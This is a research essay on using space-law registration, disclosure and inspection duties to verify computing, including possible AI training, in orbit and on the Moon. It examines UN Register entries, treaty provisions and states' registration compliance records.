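# Registration and inspection in space law as tools for verifying computing in orbit and on the Moon

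## Verification and the space treaties

Space law consists of the treaties and national rules that govern what states and companies do in outer space. States register the objects they launch and may visit one another's installations on the Moon. Diplomats negotiated these provisions in the 1960s and 1970s, when they worried about nuclear weapons in orbit and damage from falling hardware. The same provisions could be used for verification, which means checking by evidence whether a state has done what it declared or promised. Several companies now plan to move large-scale computing into orbit, and whether the provisions could help verify it is a newer and mostly untested question.

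### Correctness and completeness

Verification consists of two tasks, checking that a state's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. A declaration is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state left out nothing it should have declared. Both terms come from the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors then check the declarations.

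A state's declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. If a state declares a data centre with 1,000 processors for weather forecasting, but the building holds 5,000, most of them training AI models, the declaration is incorrect. If the declared centre matches its description but the state secretly runs another in a disused mine, the declaration is accurate but incomplete. Inspectors can find the extra processors by visiting the declared site, but they cannot locate the mine from the declaration.

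The IAEA's experience in Iraq showed the difference between verifying that a state's declaration is correct and verifying that it is complete. According to a US Department of Energy safeguards booklet (2021), the agency uncovered a covert Iraqi nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and in 1995 its Board of Governors reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should verify both. The word "reaffirmed" has some legal significance because it implies that the agency already had the authority to look for undeclared material. Established law and practice support that reading, though some states have challenged it in recent years. A space agreement that doesn't mention completeness could lead to a similar dispute.

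Completeness also remains much harder to establish, even with inspectors and a right of entry. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives the IAEA's results for that year. The agency could reach a finding about completeness for only 75 of the 190 states, about two in five, where it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 more, it could vouch only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared material and activities. All 61 had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. An article in the IAEA's Bulletin concluded more generally that nobody can deal with the completeness problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned.

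### Four sources of evidence

Evidence for either task can come from declarations, from on-site inspection, from observation at a distance, or from the records of national regulators.

A declaration is a state's own account of what it has and does. It proves little by itself, but without one, verifiers have nothing to compare other evidence with. A false declaration also gives other states something definite to object to. In space law, the main declarations are the entries that states send to a United Nations register and the more general notices they give about their activities.

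On-site inspection puts people or instruments inside a facility, where they can count machines and attach seals. It works very well for checking that a state's list of facilities is correct, but it helps check that the list is complete only if inspectors may also ask to enter places the state never listed. Space law provides for visits to facilities on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not to satellites in orbit.

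A state can monitor others from a distance using its own satellites, radars, telescopes and radio receivers, which arms-control lawyers call national technical means. It does not need permission or entry to another state's territory or facilities, so remote observation is the most likely way to find an object that its owner never declared. It is much less useful for determining what the processors inside a satellite are computing.

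Regulators keep records for purposes other than verification. A company must apply to a government to launch a satellite or transmit from one, and its application may describe the system in far more detail than the government later gives the United Nations. A regulator can also press a company under its jurisdiction for answers, which a foreign government cannot do.

Some of these sources are more independent of the state under scrutiny than others. Declarations and licensing files both come from that state, or from companies that answer to it. The files may help to expose a company that has misled an honest government. But if the government itself is hiding something, even a perfect match between its register and its licensing files shows only that its officials were consistent. Comparing a state's paperwork with something that another party saw or measured is more informative.

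Nuclear safeguards depend on such comparisons. In 2014 the IAEA (2015) received almost a million accounting entries from states, carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks, spent about 13,000 days in the field, and analysed more than 400 satellite images. Its regular budget for this work was 131 million euros. Anyone trying to verify activity in orbit would have to work with almost the opposite mix, in which declarations are brief, nobody has a right of entry, and most of the evidence comes from remote observation.

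### The treaties and their parties

Five United Nations treaties form the core of space law. The duties to disclose and the rights to inspect are in three of them. The other two, on the rescue of astronauts and on liability for damage, matter little here.

The foundational space treaty is the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), known as the Outer Space Treaty, which began as an arms control measure. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, Western governments proposed in 1957 to reserve space for peaceful and scientific purposes, but the Soviet Union, which was preparing to launch the first satellite, rejected the idea. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate drafts in June 1966 and agreed on a text within six months. The treaty prohibits nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction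 in orbit and reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes.

Four of its articles bear on verification:

- Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. A government that keeps this promise should therefore have some record of every private satellite it is responsible for.
- Article VIII leaves jurisdiction and control over an object with the state that carries it on its registry.
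- Article XI commits states to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their space activities, so far as this is feasible and practicable.
- Article XII opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits by other parties.

The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, or Registration Convention, came into force in 1976. Each party keeps a national register and sends the Secretary-General a few details about each object, including its general function. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) maintains the UN Register and publishes what states send in. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* traces the Register to 1962, when it was used to aid diplomatic discussion; it later became a way to identify which state is responsible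 and liable for an object. To settle who pays for a collision, a government needs to know whose satellite was involved much more than it needs to know what the satellite was computing.

The Moon Agreement, opened for signature in December 1979 and in force since July 1984, imposes greater disclosure and inspection obligations on its parties, but few states have accepted it. The table compares the official totals in UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) with a later count in *Pengukuhan Ekosistem Perundangan Angkasa Negara di Peringkat Antarabangsa* (2026), from Malaysia's science ministry (MOSTI).

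| Treaty | In force since | Parties, 1 January 2025 (UNOOSA) | Parties, September 2025 (MOSTI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 116 | 118 |
| Registration Convention | 1976 | 76 | 79 |
| Moon Agreement | 1984 | 17 | 17 |

The two new parties to the Outer Space Treaty are Latvia and Malaysia. The entry for the *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* in the Dutch Treaty Database dates Malaysia's ratification to 21 October 2025, so the ministry's September figure was slightly premature. All the major spacefaring states belong to the Outer Space Treaty. The Registration Convention has about forty fewer parties. The Moon Agreement has 17, including Australia, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, France and India signed without ratifying, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. The agreement's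 stronger provisions therefore do not bind the states most likely to put computers on the Moon.

A space object is anything launched into Earth orbit or beyond. The Registration Convention's definition includes the object's component parts as well as the launch vehicle and its parts, so a spent rocket stage is also a space object. The payload is the satellite or probe that the launch is meant to deliver. Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Registration Convention uses the word, but it is useful because computing takes place in payloads, while counts of space objects may also include rocket stages and debris. An orbital data centre may be one satellite or a linked group of satellites whose main purpose is computing. Each satellite in a group is a separate space object, even if the group works as a single computer.

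States discuss all these treaties in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which has a legal and a scientific subcommittee. The committee had 110 member states and 62 permanent observers in 2026, according to the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit organisation that is one of the observers. UNOOSA describes itself in *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) as the secretariat of the committee and its subcommittees. COPUOS is a forum for negotiation, and UNOOSA supports it and publishes what states submit. Unlike the IAEA, neither has inspectors.

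### Computing and the existing duties

No treaty now limits computing in space or specifically requires a state to report it. The Outer Space Treaty's prohibitions concern such things as weapons, military activity on celestial bodies and claims of sovereignty, and a satellite full of processors breaches none of them merely by computing. States therefore have no commitments on computing in space to verify, but the duties they have already accepted might yield useful evidence for a future agreement that included some.

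One practical reason to start from existing duties is that new ones are hard to obtain. Under Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties, now 60 states, accept it, and it binds only the states that accept it. In April 2026 the US delegation told the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee that "we do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues of space activity, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The delegation was open to better implementation of the existing rules and to non-binding guidance, and pointed to several US submissions under Article XI since 2024. A working group of the subcommittee is preparing a template for such information, as its chair reported in another United Nations transcript. A template could make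 voluntary disclosures fuller and easier to compare, but it would not oblige a reluctant state to disclose more.

Verifying computing in orbit became a practical question on 25 November 2026, when the US communications regulator authorised SpaceX to deploy up to one million data-centre satellites. Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) cites a Secure World Foundation list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, four of them outside the United States. SpaceX has until November 2033 to deploy its first satellite and until November 2040 to deploy its last, so governments still have some time to decide what information they want.

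A provision meant for verification has to specify who must disclose what and when, who may check, and what happens if the disclosure doesn't match other evidence. The Moon Agreement covers each of these, according to *Moon Agreement*, an overview by the non-proliferation organisation NTI. Its parties must report the time, purposes, locations, orbital parameters and duration of every Moon mission as soon as possible after launch, and the results once the mission is over. During missions of more than 60 days they must report every 30 days, but after six months they need add only significant new information, so a state running a permanent computing station might soon have little left to report. Any party may check, alone or with help from others. If it suspects a breach, it may request consultations, which the other state must enter without delay, and the UN Secretary-General passes the outcome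 on to all parties.

The Outer Space Treaty, which binds far more states, is vaguer on most of these points. Article XI sets no deadline and requires disclosure only to the extent feasible and practicable. It designates no one to judge what meets that standard, so in practice the disclosing state decides. The treaty also has no dedicated procedure for a mismatch between what a state declares and what it does. Article IX lets a state request consultations when it has reason to believe that another's planned activity would cause potentially harmful interference with peaceful uses of space, but a satellite that does more computing than its owner declared would not ordinarily interfere with anyone.

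## What states must disclose about their space objects

The rules on registering satellites are more definite than Article XI. They specify who must report an object, to whom, and what the report must contain. Governments began with a voluntary scheme in 1961 and added treaty obligations in the 1970s, and both are still in use.

### The 1961 resolution

The voluntary scheme rests on part B of resolution 1721, the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961). The Assembly called upon states launching objects into orbit or beyond to send information promptly to COPUOS, through the Secretary-General, and asked the Secretary-General to keep a public registry of that information. It did not specify what the information should include, and a resolution of this kind does not bind states, so a government could send a single line or nothing.

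States outside the Registration Convention still use this route. By 2016 the register under the resolution held nearly 6,000 objects, according to *Registration of Space Objects with the United Nations Secretary-General*, and UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) includes a new submission from Croatia. UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study of how 46 states and the European Space Agency handle registration, lists 22 states that have registered objects this way. They include Israel and Iran, which launch satellites on their own rockets and have no duty to give the United Nations the specific facts that the Convention requires.

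### Launching States and the State of registry

The Registration Convention turned the request into a duty for its parties. Under Article II, a launching State must enter any object launched into Earth orbit or beyond in a national register, and must inform the UN Secretary-General that it has set up this register. The State of registry decides what its register contains and how to maintain it.

National registers vary widely as a result. UNOOSA found that one state lists satellites in an annex to its aircraft register, and that several states with only a few satellites use something as informal as a spreadsheet. Some governments publish their registers online, while others release them only on request. In one state, the registering authority may ask operators to clarify what they report, but it has no power to inspect or verify anything and takes no responsibility for the accuracy of the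 reports.

A state is a Launching State if it launches an object or procures the launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or facility. One satellite can therefore have several Launching States. Suppose a company in Luxembourg buys a launch from an American firm that flies from New Zealand. New Zealand qualifies through its territory, and the United States probably qualifies through the firm. Luxembourg qualifies if a private company's purchase counts as procurement by its state, which the Convention leaves open. Some governments have settled this by including launches by their nationals abroad in their own definitions. The equally authentic Spanish text complicates the question further by using a verb meaning "promote" where the English has "procure".

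Only one state can be the State of registry, and Article II requires the Launching States to choose it jointly. Tăiatu and Hobe point out in *Registration of Space Objects* that a state must register an object to retain jurisdiction and control over it. Many of the officials whom UNOOSA interviewed favour the state with effective control of the satellite, which they call "the hand on the joystick". Officials also consider who licensed the satellite and who owns it. One country has since changed its law to favour the state with authority over whoever controls the satellite. That test suits verification better, because a state with authority over an operator can make it answer questions.

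The Convention has no rule for when the Launching States cannot agree on which of them will register an object, or when none volunteers. It sets no deadline for the decision and names no default state. Officials call a satellite left unregistered in this way an orphan satellite. States with spaceports are reluctant to register foreign customers' satellites, partly because of liability, and some do so only as a last resort. Others refuse to authorise a launch until some state has agreed to register the payload.

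An orphan satellite, one that no state has registered, may also fall outside the duty to report to the United Nations. Article II places the duty to register on Launching States, but Article IV requires information only from a State of registry, about objects on its own register. The Launching States of an orphan satellite may all be in breach of Article II, but the wording of Article IV does not require any of them to describe the satellite to the United Nations.

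Selling a satellite in orbit also complicates registration. The Convention defines the State of registry as a Launching State, but the buyer's state may have had no part in the launch. Some governments told UNOOSA that the seller's state must then remain the State of registry, even if the new owner is in another country. Others transfer the registration by agreement. Without a transfer, a company could build a computing fleet from second-hand satellites that the UN Register still lists under the previous owners' states.

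### The five items

Article IV lists what the State of registry must send to the Secretary-General about each object:

- the name of the Launching State or States
- a designator or registration number
- the date of launch and its territory or location
- the basic orbital parameters, namely nodal period, inclination, apogee and perigee
- the general function of the object

The Convention makes no exception for military satellites, although UNOOSA found that some governments regard them as "deniable" and see no need to register them. An operator may obtain one licence for a whole constellation, but the Convention requires its government to register each satellite individually, and Article IV does not require it to disclose links between them. An orbital data centre of 500 satellites would therefore appear as 500 entries, and similar names and orbits might be the only signs that the satellites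 worked as a single computer.

A state must send the five items "as soon as practicable". According to UNOOSA, governments interpret this as anything from days to years. The Convention sets no fixed deadline, so other states would find it hard to prove that a late report was a breach. It also does not require advance notice, because the duty begins with the launch, though some states exchange pre-launch notifications under a separate arrangement, the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation.

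After the first report, the state's only continuing duty is to notify the Secretary-General, as soon as practicable and to the greatest extent feasible, when an object it has reported is no longer in Earth orbit. Article IV allows the state to send additional information "from time to time", but the state need not report that it has moved a satellite to a different orbit or given it a different purpose.

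### A US entry in detail

The US submission for May and June 2025 is an example of what a state discloses under these duties. It is United Nations document ST/SG/SER.E/1302, one of many titled *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025). The first line is for a satellite in Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation.

| Column | Entry | Meaning |
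|---|---|---|
| International designation | 2025-091A | Object A from the 91st successful launch of 2025 |
| Name | Starlink-33932 | The operator's name for the satellite |
| Date of launch | 2 May 2025 | |
| Location of launch | AFETR | US Air Force Eastern Test Range |
| Nodal period | 94.26 minutes | Time for one trip around Earth |
| Inclination | 43 degrees | Tilt of the orbit relative to the equator |
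| Apogee | 483 km | Greatest height above the surface |
| Perigee | 482 km | Least height above the surface |
| General function | C | Practical applications of space technology |

The international designation helps a verifier by linking the registry entry to a tracked object. The US Space Force nominally assigns these designations, so for other countries' satellites the designation comes from outside the registering state.

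A reader can partly check the orbital figures against one another. By Kepler's third law, the period of an orbit is T = 2π√(a³/μ), where a is the average of the satellite's greatest and least distances from Earth's centre, and μ, about 398,600 km³/s², measures the strength of Earth's gravity. Adding Earth's radius of 6,378 km to an average height of 482.5 km gives a = 6,860.5 km and a period of about 94.25 minutes, almost exactly the figure in the entry. This check would probably reveal a typing error in one number, but it wouldn't reveal an invented orbit if the inventor had done the same calculation.

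Nobody could find the satellite from these four numbers alone. They give the size, shape and tilt of the orbit, but not which way the orbit faces or where the satellite is along it at a given moment. One state told UNOOSA that it was considering adding two-line elements, the standard tracking data, to its national register.

The figures are also for a single date, 31 May 2025. On that day Starlink-33911, from the same launch, was about 75 km lower than Starlink-33932, and may well have changed height since. The United States need not report a change in height unless the satellite leaves orbit.

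For general function, the United States chooses among five letters:

- A: spacecraft for investigating spaceflight techniques and technology
- B: spacecraft for research and exploration of the upper atmosphere or outer space
- C: spacecraft for practical applications and uses of space technology, "such as weather or communications"
- D: spent rocket stages, shrouds and other non-functional objects
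- E: reusable space transportation systems

The letters barely distinguish one kind of object from another. The United States registered several hundred objects for these two months, and all but one have the letter C. The exception is Axiom-4, a crewed mission, which has an E. The objects marked C include a navigation satellite, a radio broadcasting satellite, and three satellites near geostationary orbit named only USA 546, USA 547 and USA 548. An orbital data centre would probably get a C as well. That entry would be correct, but it would give other states no hint that the satellite was for computing.

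The entry also has no column for the satellite's mass, its electrical power, the area of the radiators that shed its heat, or the number and type of its processors. Another state might use these figures to estimate how much computing the satellite could do. The entry doesn't list the operator either, though in this case readers can infer it from the name Starlink.

The US table also has no column for the Launching State, although this is the first item in Article IV. In its covering note, the US government says it is "not necessarily a launching State for each of the space objects it registers", and describes this as a long-standing practice that helps make the treaties effective in practice. The practice probably does put satellites on the UN Register that would otherwise be missing. But it fits poorly with the Convention, under which only a Launching State can be the State of registry.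 It also prevents other governments from treating a US entry as an admission that the United States is a Launching State, and so potentially liable for damage.

Global-32, one of the satellites in the submission, was launched from Rocket Lab's complex in New Zealand. That makes New Zealand a Launching State, but readers have to infer this from the abbreviation for the launch site.

### Russian and Chinese descriptions

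Russia and China describe the function of their satellites in words, so they can disclose more or less than the American letters do. Russia's submission for September 2025, ST/SG/SER.E/1309 in the same United Nations series (2025), covers three satellites. For the cargo ship Progress MS-32, it lists supplies for the International Space Station, including fuel, water, oxygen and food. For Cosmos-2595 and Cosmos-2596, the entire description is "Assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence of the Russian Federation". Even this identifies the customer, which the letter C does not. The orbital figures for the two Cosmos satellites are less informative. They include a perigee of about 56 km, far too low for a satellite to stay in orbit, so they presumably describe an early stage of the flight.

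China's descriptions vary much more. Document ST/SG/SER.E/1237, from the same United Nations series (2025), covers 179 objects that China launched in 2023. One entry describes a satellite that will broadcast a high school's song around the world and let pupils run physics experiments in orbit. Another describes at length a test of cheap, mass-produced internet satellites. Many others contain only "Remote sensing satellite" or "Test satellite", and the entries for ten satellites named Tianmu-1 list no function, although Article IV requires one.

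Two of the Chinese entries, for the satellites Qilu 2 and Qilu 3, come close to mentioning computing. Both satellites have cameras, laser communications and what China calls "smart payloads", which may mean equipment for processing images on board. China gave no figures for the smart payloads' capacity.

The Chinese submission also shows that a state can register every satellite and still leave others unable to tell them apart. It includes 41 satellites from a single launch on 15 June 2023, and their entries differ only in name. All 41 have the same orbital figures, the same three-word function and the designation 2023-085, without the final letter that would distinguish one from another. Another state could confirm that the right number of satellites was in orbit, but could not match a particular satellite with its entry.

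Vague descriptions are common for military satellites. UNOOSA collected examples of states' wording, including "Earth observation" and "Satellite conducting missions assigned by the Government". The Convention does not define "general function", and states can reasonably argue that the word "general" makes such phrases enough. A government could truthfully use the second description for a satellite full of processors.

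### Voluntary additions

In December 2007, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 62/101, *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), which calls for fuller and more uniform reporting but is not binding. UNOOSA then drew up an optional model form for states.

| Part of the form | Main contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | The five Convention items and the date of re-entry or landing | Mostly compulsory for parties to the Convention |
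| B | Date when the object stops working or moves to a disposal orbit; geostationary position; website | Recommended by resolution 62/101 |
| C | New owner or operator; new orbital position; new function | Recommended by resolution 62/101 |
| D | Owner or operator; launch vehicle; celestial body that the object orbits; other information | Voluntary |

A willing government could describe an orbital data centre quite fully on this form. UNOOSA's instructions suggest listing mission objectives and frequency plans in the general-function box, and allow an extra page if the box is too small. Reporting a later change of function is more awkward because the box for it is in Part C, which covers satellites that pass to a new owner or operator. If a company keeps its satellite but switches it from relaying data to processing data, its government would have to report the change under "other information".

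The form has had some effect. More than two-thirds of the registering states in UNOOSA's study use it, and nearly two-thirds named an owner or operator in their latest submission. But these entries may not be very informative. In the Chinese submission, many are just the word "China", although the one for Tianyi-26 identifies a company in Changsha.

The latest guidance is UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025), which came out of a British-funded programme of interviews and meetings described in UNOOSA's *The Registration Project*. The toolkit encourages governments to settle the State of registry before launch, to keep a contact at each operator, and to update their registers when a satellite changes hands or re-enters the atmosphere. UNOOSA presents it as a practical guide to what states already do, and it creates no new obligations.

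Making any of these additions mandatory would require amending the Convention, and under Article IX an amendment would bind only the parties that accepted it. Article X provides for a review conference if one third of the parties (27 of 79) request it and a majority (40) agree. The conference would have to consider technological developments, particularly those relating to the identification of space objects.

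### Notices under Article XI

Unlike registration, which covers objects, Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to report on the activities it conducts, whether or not it was a Launching State. The "nature" and "conduct" of an activity could naturally include what a satellite computes, and for whom. The duty lasts as long as the activity, so in principle it covers changes of use that Article IV of the Registration Convention lets a state leave unreported.

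Since each state judges for itself what is "feasible and practicable", a government could plausibly argue that the phrase excuses it from revealing military secrets or a company's confidential designs. It would find it harder to justify withholding facts that its own regulator had already published. But a government that sent only two sentences about a large computing constellation could still claim to have complied.

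States have used Article XI for several purposes. Some told UNOOSA that they had used it to report satellites they could not register because they were not Launching States. UNOOSA lists Article XI notices in an online index, along with notices under UN principles on remote sensing and on nuclear power in space. The index includes April 2024 notes from the United States and the Netherlands. A state that wanted to announce a computing project promptly could already do so through Article XI, under which the Secretary-General should be prepared to pass on information "immediately and effectively".

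### Objects on the Moon

The Registration Convention applies to objects launched into Earth orbit "or beyond", so a state must register a lunar lander. Article IV requires the state to report orbital parameters, which a lander no longer has once it has landed, but does not require a position on the surface. If the state had already reported the lander in Earth orbit, it must also notify the Secretary-General that the lander has left that orbit, but it need not say where the lander went.

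The model form only partly fills the gap. It has a box for the celestial body that an object orbits and another for the date of a landing, but none for coordinates. US submissions include a heading for objects the country has placed on other celestial bodies, and the entry for both May and June 2025 was "None". One government told UNOOSA that it had added a category to its national template for an object bound for another celestial body. These practices are useful, but a government that wants to visit an installation under Article XII needs to know its location, which registration does not guarantee.

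Registration rules are harder to apply to construction on the Moon. A computing station assembled from several launches might have several entries on the UN Register, perhaps from different states, and none for the station as a whole. An official whom UNOOSA interviewed asked how states should register an object 3D-printed on the Moon. The Convention doesn't clearly answer this, because it covers objects that a state launches, and the printed object would not have been launched. Others wondered when to report equipment that stops working or is later reused or stripped for parts.

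Several officials suggested sharing this kind of information under Article XI, because it expressly covers locations. A group of experts at the International Institute of Space Law recommends that such notices include a mission timeline, a list of partners and a description of the technical approach, with links to any earlier submission about the launch (IISL 2026). For complex activities, such as those on the surface of a celestial body, the group suggests that states might also describe the payloads on board. A state could disclose a large computer on the Moon in that description, but the proposal leaves the decision to the state.

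### How the United Nations handles submissions

The Convention gives everyone "full and open access" to the UN Register, which UNOOSA keeps for the Secretary-General. UNOOSA staff check that a submission has come through official channels, that the state has used the right legal route, and that no other state has registered the same object. They also check the data for technical problems. UNOOSA calls part of this process "verification", but it is much narrower than verification in arms control, because the staff do not investigate whether a satellite does what its government claims.

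The US and Russian submissions both have a footnote saying that the data appear "in the form in which they were received". UNOOSA published the entries for the Cosmos satellites with the 56 km perigee, and those for the Tianmu-1 satellites without a function. It may ask a government about an omission, but the Convention gives it no power to demand an answer or to correct an entry itself. Under Article VI, a party can ask other states to help identify an object that has damaged its property or may be hazardous, but this procedure does not cover doubts about a satellite's purpose.

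UNOOSA can draw attention to gaps in registration through its Online Index of Objects Launched into Outer Space, which combines official registrations with information from the US Space Force's tracking website, national agencies and the media. It marks the unofficial information with square brackets and green highlighting. The index includes functional objects that no state has registered, so anyone can use it to look for missing registrations. During interviews for its 2023 study, UNOOSA reviewed the registration status of satellites with the governments responsible for them, and it later received registrations for some older objects. UNOOSA had no power to compel governments to submit these.

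## How far states comply with registration

States register most of the satellites they launch, but their record is worse for secret satellites, which other governments have most reason to check. Researchers need a separate list of satellites to measure compliance, because the UN Register does not show which ones are missing.

### The 2018 study

Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, listed 7,113 payloads that reached space between October 1957 and December 2014. They compiled the list by comparing the US catalogue of tracked objects with published information and astronomers' observations, then checked it against the documents that states had sent to the United Nations. By July 2017, states had registered 6,728 of the payloads, or 94.6%.

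One of the three, the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, had been compiling these documents since the 1990s. UNOOSA has since built its own public database, but McDowell kept up his compilation as an independent assessment. Compiling such a list requires some judgement about what counts as a payload. *Complications*, a page on McDowell's website, discusses 52 special cases among about 6,500 satellites, including small instruments attached to spent rocket stages. A compiler would likewise have to decide whether a computer attached to a rocket stage counts as a payload.

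Of the 385 missing payloads, 59 dated from 2014, which the researchers attributed to slow paperwork. The other 326 were older. Of these, the United States owned 114, China 34, and Russia (including the former Soviet Union) 27. The US total is high partly because the country has launched so many satellites. It also includes 32 that had fallen back to Earth before the General Assembly first asked for registrations in December 1961.

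Jakhu and colleagues identified a probable cause for each gap in registration. An updated table, *Unregistered Satellites*, extends the analysis to launches up to the end of 2016.

| Probable cause | Launches to end of 2013 | Launches to end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| State thought the object fell outside the duty | 71 | 87 |
| Deliberate omission | 17 | 20 |
| Accidental omission | 71 | 140 |
| Dispute or confusion over which state should register | 51 | 76 |
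| State had not started registering, or never has | 55 | 66 |
| State registers intermittently, reason unknown | 22 | 17 |
| No recent submission from the state | 36 | 63 |
| Total | 323 | 469 |

The first column adds up to 323, three fewer than the figure in the study's text. The second column includes very recent launches, so part of the increase is ordinary delay in registering them. In *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani put the overall registration rate for launches to the end of 2016 at 93.8%, or 7,106 of 7,575 payloads.

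Many of the accidental omissions were clerical errors. The United States forgot to register eight satellites from September 2013. Eleven Soviet satellites are missing, probably because a document for July and August 1970 was never written or was lost. The updated table also lists 14 satellites of Galileo, the European Union's navigation system. No one had registered them, including the European Space Agency (ESA), which acted as the EU's technical agent for Galileo.

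Of the 17 omissions that the researchers judged deliberate, six were Soviet planetary probes that got stuck in Earth orbit, which Moscow never acknowledged, and two were Soviet weapons tests in 1966. China left out six satellites built in Shanghai when it retrospectively registered its older launches, and later omitted a military satellite. The other two were secret US satellites.

### Why a high rate can mislead

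Seventeen satellites out of 7,113 is about one in 420. That may be a respectable record for settling who pays for a collision, but it offers a verifier little reassurance, because a percentage counts every satellite equally. If a state registered 9,990 internet satellites and concealed ten that train AI models, its compliance rate would be 99.9%, but its declaration would omit every satellite that a computing agreement was meant to cover.

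The true number of deliberate omissions may well be higher than 17. The researchers could list only satellites that somebody had noticed, so a satellite kept completely secret would be missing from both the Register and the study. They also had to infer motives without inside information, and a government that had hidden a satellite would have reason to let others blame a clerical error.

The rate also measures only whether an entry exists, so a spy satellite whose description would also fit a weather satellite counts as registered. The 94.6% figure is therefore good evidence that states usually acknowledge their satellites, but much weaker evidence that they disclose what the satellites do.

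### Registrations since 2017

The detailed tables end before SpaceX began launching Starlink in large numbers, so they are now mainly of historical interest. More recent official totals show a lower rate. In November 2023, UNOOSA reported that states had registered 15,550 of almost 17,000 satellites, or a little over 91%. It put the share at about 88% in July 2025 and about 85% by February 2026.

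The registration rate fell because launches grew faster than registrations. States registered 2,395 satellites in 2024 (UNOOSA, 2025) and a record 2,636 in 2025 (UNOOSA, 2026). Ex Terra JSC's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026) cites the Satellite Industry Association's count of 4,434 satellites launched in 2025, 65% more than the year before. An Indian report covered by the news site Brahmand gives a slightly lower figure of 4,198 operational satellites.

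The 2,636 objects registered in 2025 equal 59% of the 4,434 launched that year. This is not the year's compliance rate, because some of the registrations were for older satellites and governments will register many of the 2025 launches later. For example, the 179 objects China launched in 2023 went onto the Register on the last day of 2024.

A rough calculation suggests that late registration could explain most of the decline. Adding the 2024 and 2025 figures to the 2023 totals gives about 20,600 registered satellites out of 24,100, which matches UNOOSA's 85%. The roughly 3,500 unregistered satellites are fewer than the number launched in 2025 alone. But these totals do not show which satellites are missing, so they cannot rule out a rise in the number that are never registered.

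The 2018 study shows that registration rates for recent launches can look too low if they are checked too soon. In July 2017, UNOOSA's public pages showed registrations for only 15% of the 221 payloads launched in 2016. By December, after UNOOSA had added more data, only about 60 registrations were still missing.

### Large constellations

Starlink had 11,041 active satellites in September 2026, nearly two-thirds of the world total of 16,819, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population “rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000”*. The global registration rate therefore depends heavily on how promptly the United States registers Starlink satellites. The rate drops noticeably if it registers them a few months late, but barely changes if another country hides a handful of satellites.

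Governments register satellite constellations in different ways. The United States gives every Starlink satellite its own line. The UK government's *UK Registry of Space Objects* (2021) groups the satellites of OneWeb, another internet constellation, by launch, and adds annexes. Officials interviewed by UNOOSA asked whether to register constellations satellite by satellite or in batches. Individual entries are easier to match with tracked objects.

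In 2023, a COPUOS working group agreed on recommendations for registering large constellations. Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues urge states to implement them so that practice becomes uniform (*The need to improve registration practices*, 2024). The Legal Subcommittee has also asked UNOOSA to consider how to process constellation registrations efficiently, as part of its work on an online registration portal.

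Paperwork could become a serious problem. The US submission for May and June 2025 lists about 29 satellites per full page. At that density, entries for SpaceX's one million planned data-centre satellites would fill more than 34,000 pages. UNOOSA normally edits and translates submissions before publishing them.

### Missing entries

A satellite may be missing from the Register because a government is hiding it. The 2018 study lists PROWLER, a rumoured and highly secret US satellite from 1990, as a probable example. The researchers believe the United States also deliberately left it out of its public tracking catalogue. If so, a foreign official who compared the catalogue with the Register would have found no discrepancy.

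Other, well-known satellites are also missing from the register. Intelsat, which runs communications satellites, was an intergovernmental organisation before it became a company. The United States, where it had its headquarters, registered Intelsat's satellites until 1981 and then stopped. When Jakhu and colleagues did their research, 28 Intelsat satellites launched between 1981 and 1998 had no entry. Most no longer worked, but all were still in orbit.

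The legal dispute over Intelsat is about who had the duty to register its satellites. Under Article VII of the Registration Convention, an intergovernmental organisation can take on the Convention's duties by making a declaration, but Intelsat never made one. The United States apparently considers Intelsat alone responsible. On another reading, the United States should have registered at least 15 of the satellites and agreed with France on who would register the other 13, which the French company Arianespace launched.

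Private ownership can cause similar confusion. France launched the communications satellite Protostar 1 in 2008 for the US subsidiary of a company in Bermuda, a British territory, and none of the three governments registered it. An orbital data centre with owners, customers and launch providers in several countries could also go unregistered without anyone trying to conceal it.

Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a state has a duty to register. SpaceX launched a classified US government satellite, USA-280 or "Zuma", on 7 January 2018. *Flouting the rules on satellite registrations* (Dasgupta, 2018) recounts that some sources claimed the satellite did not reach its intended orbit, while amateur astronomers said it was operating in a covert one. If Zuma never reached orbit, failing to register it would not clearly be a breach.

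### Late entries

Jakhu and colleagues found that states usually register a satellite within one or two years of launch, but that they registered about 140 satellites after ten years or more. The United States took 24 years to register the secret military satellite USA 72 and left out its orbit.

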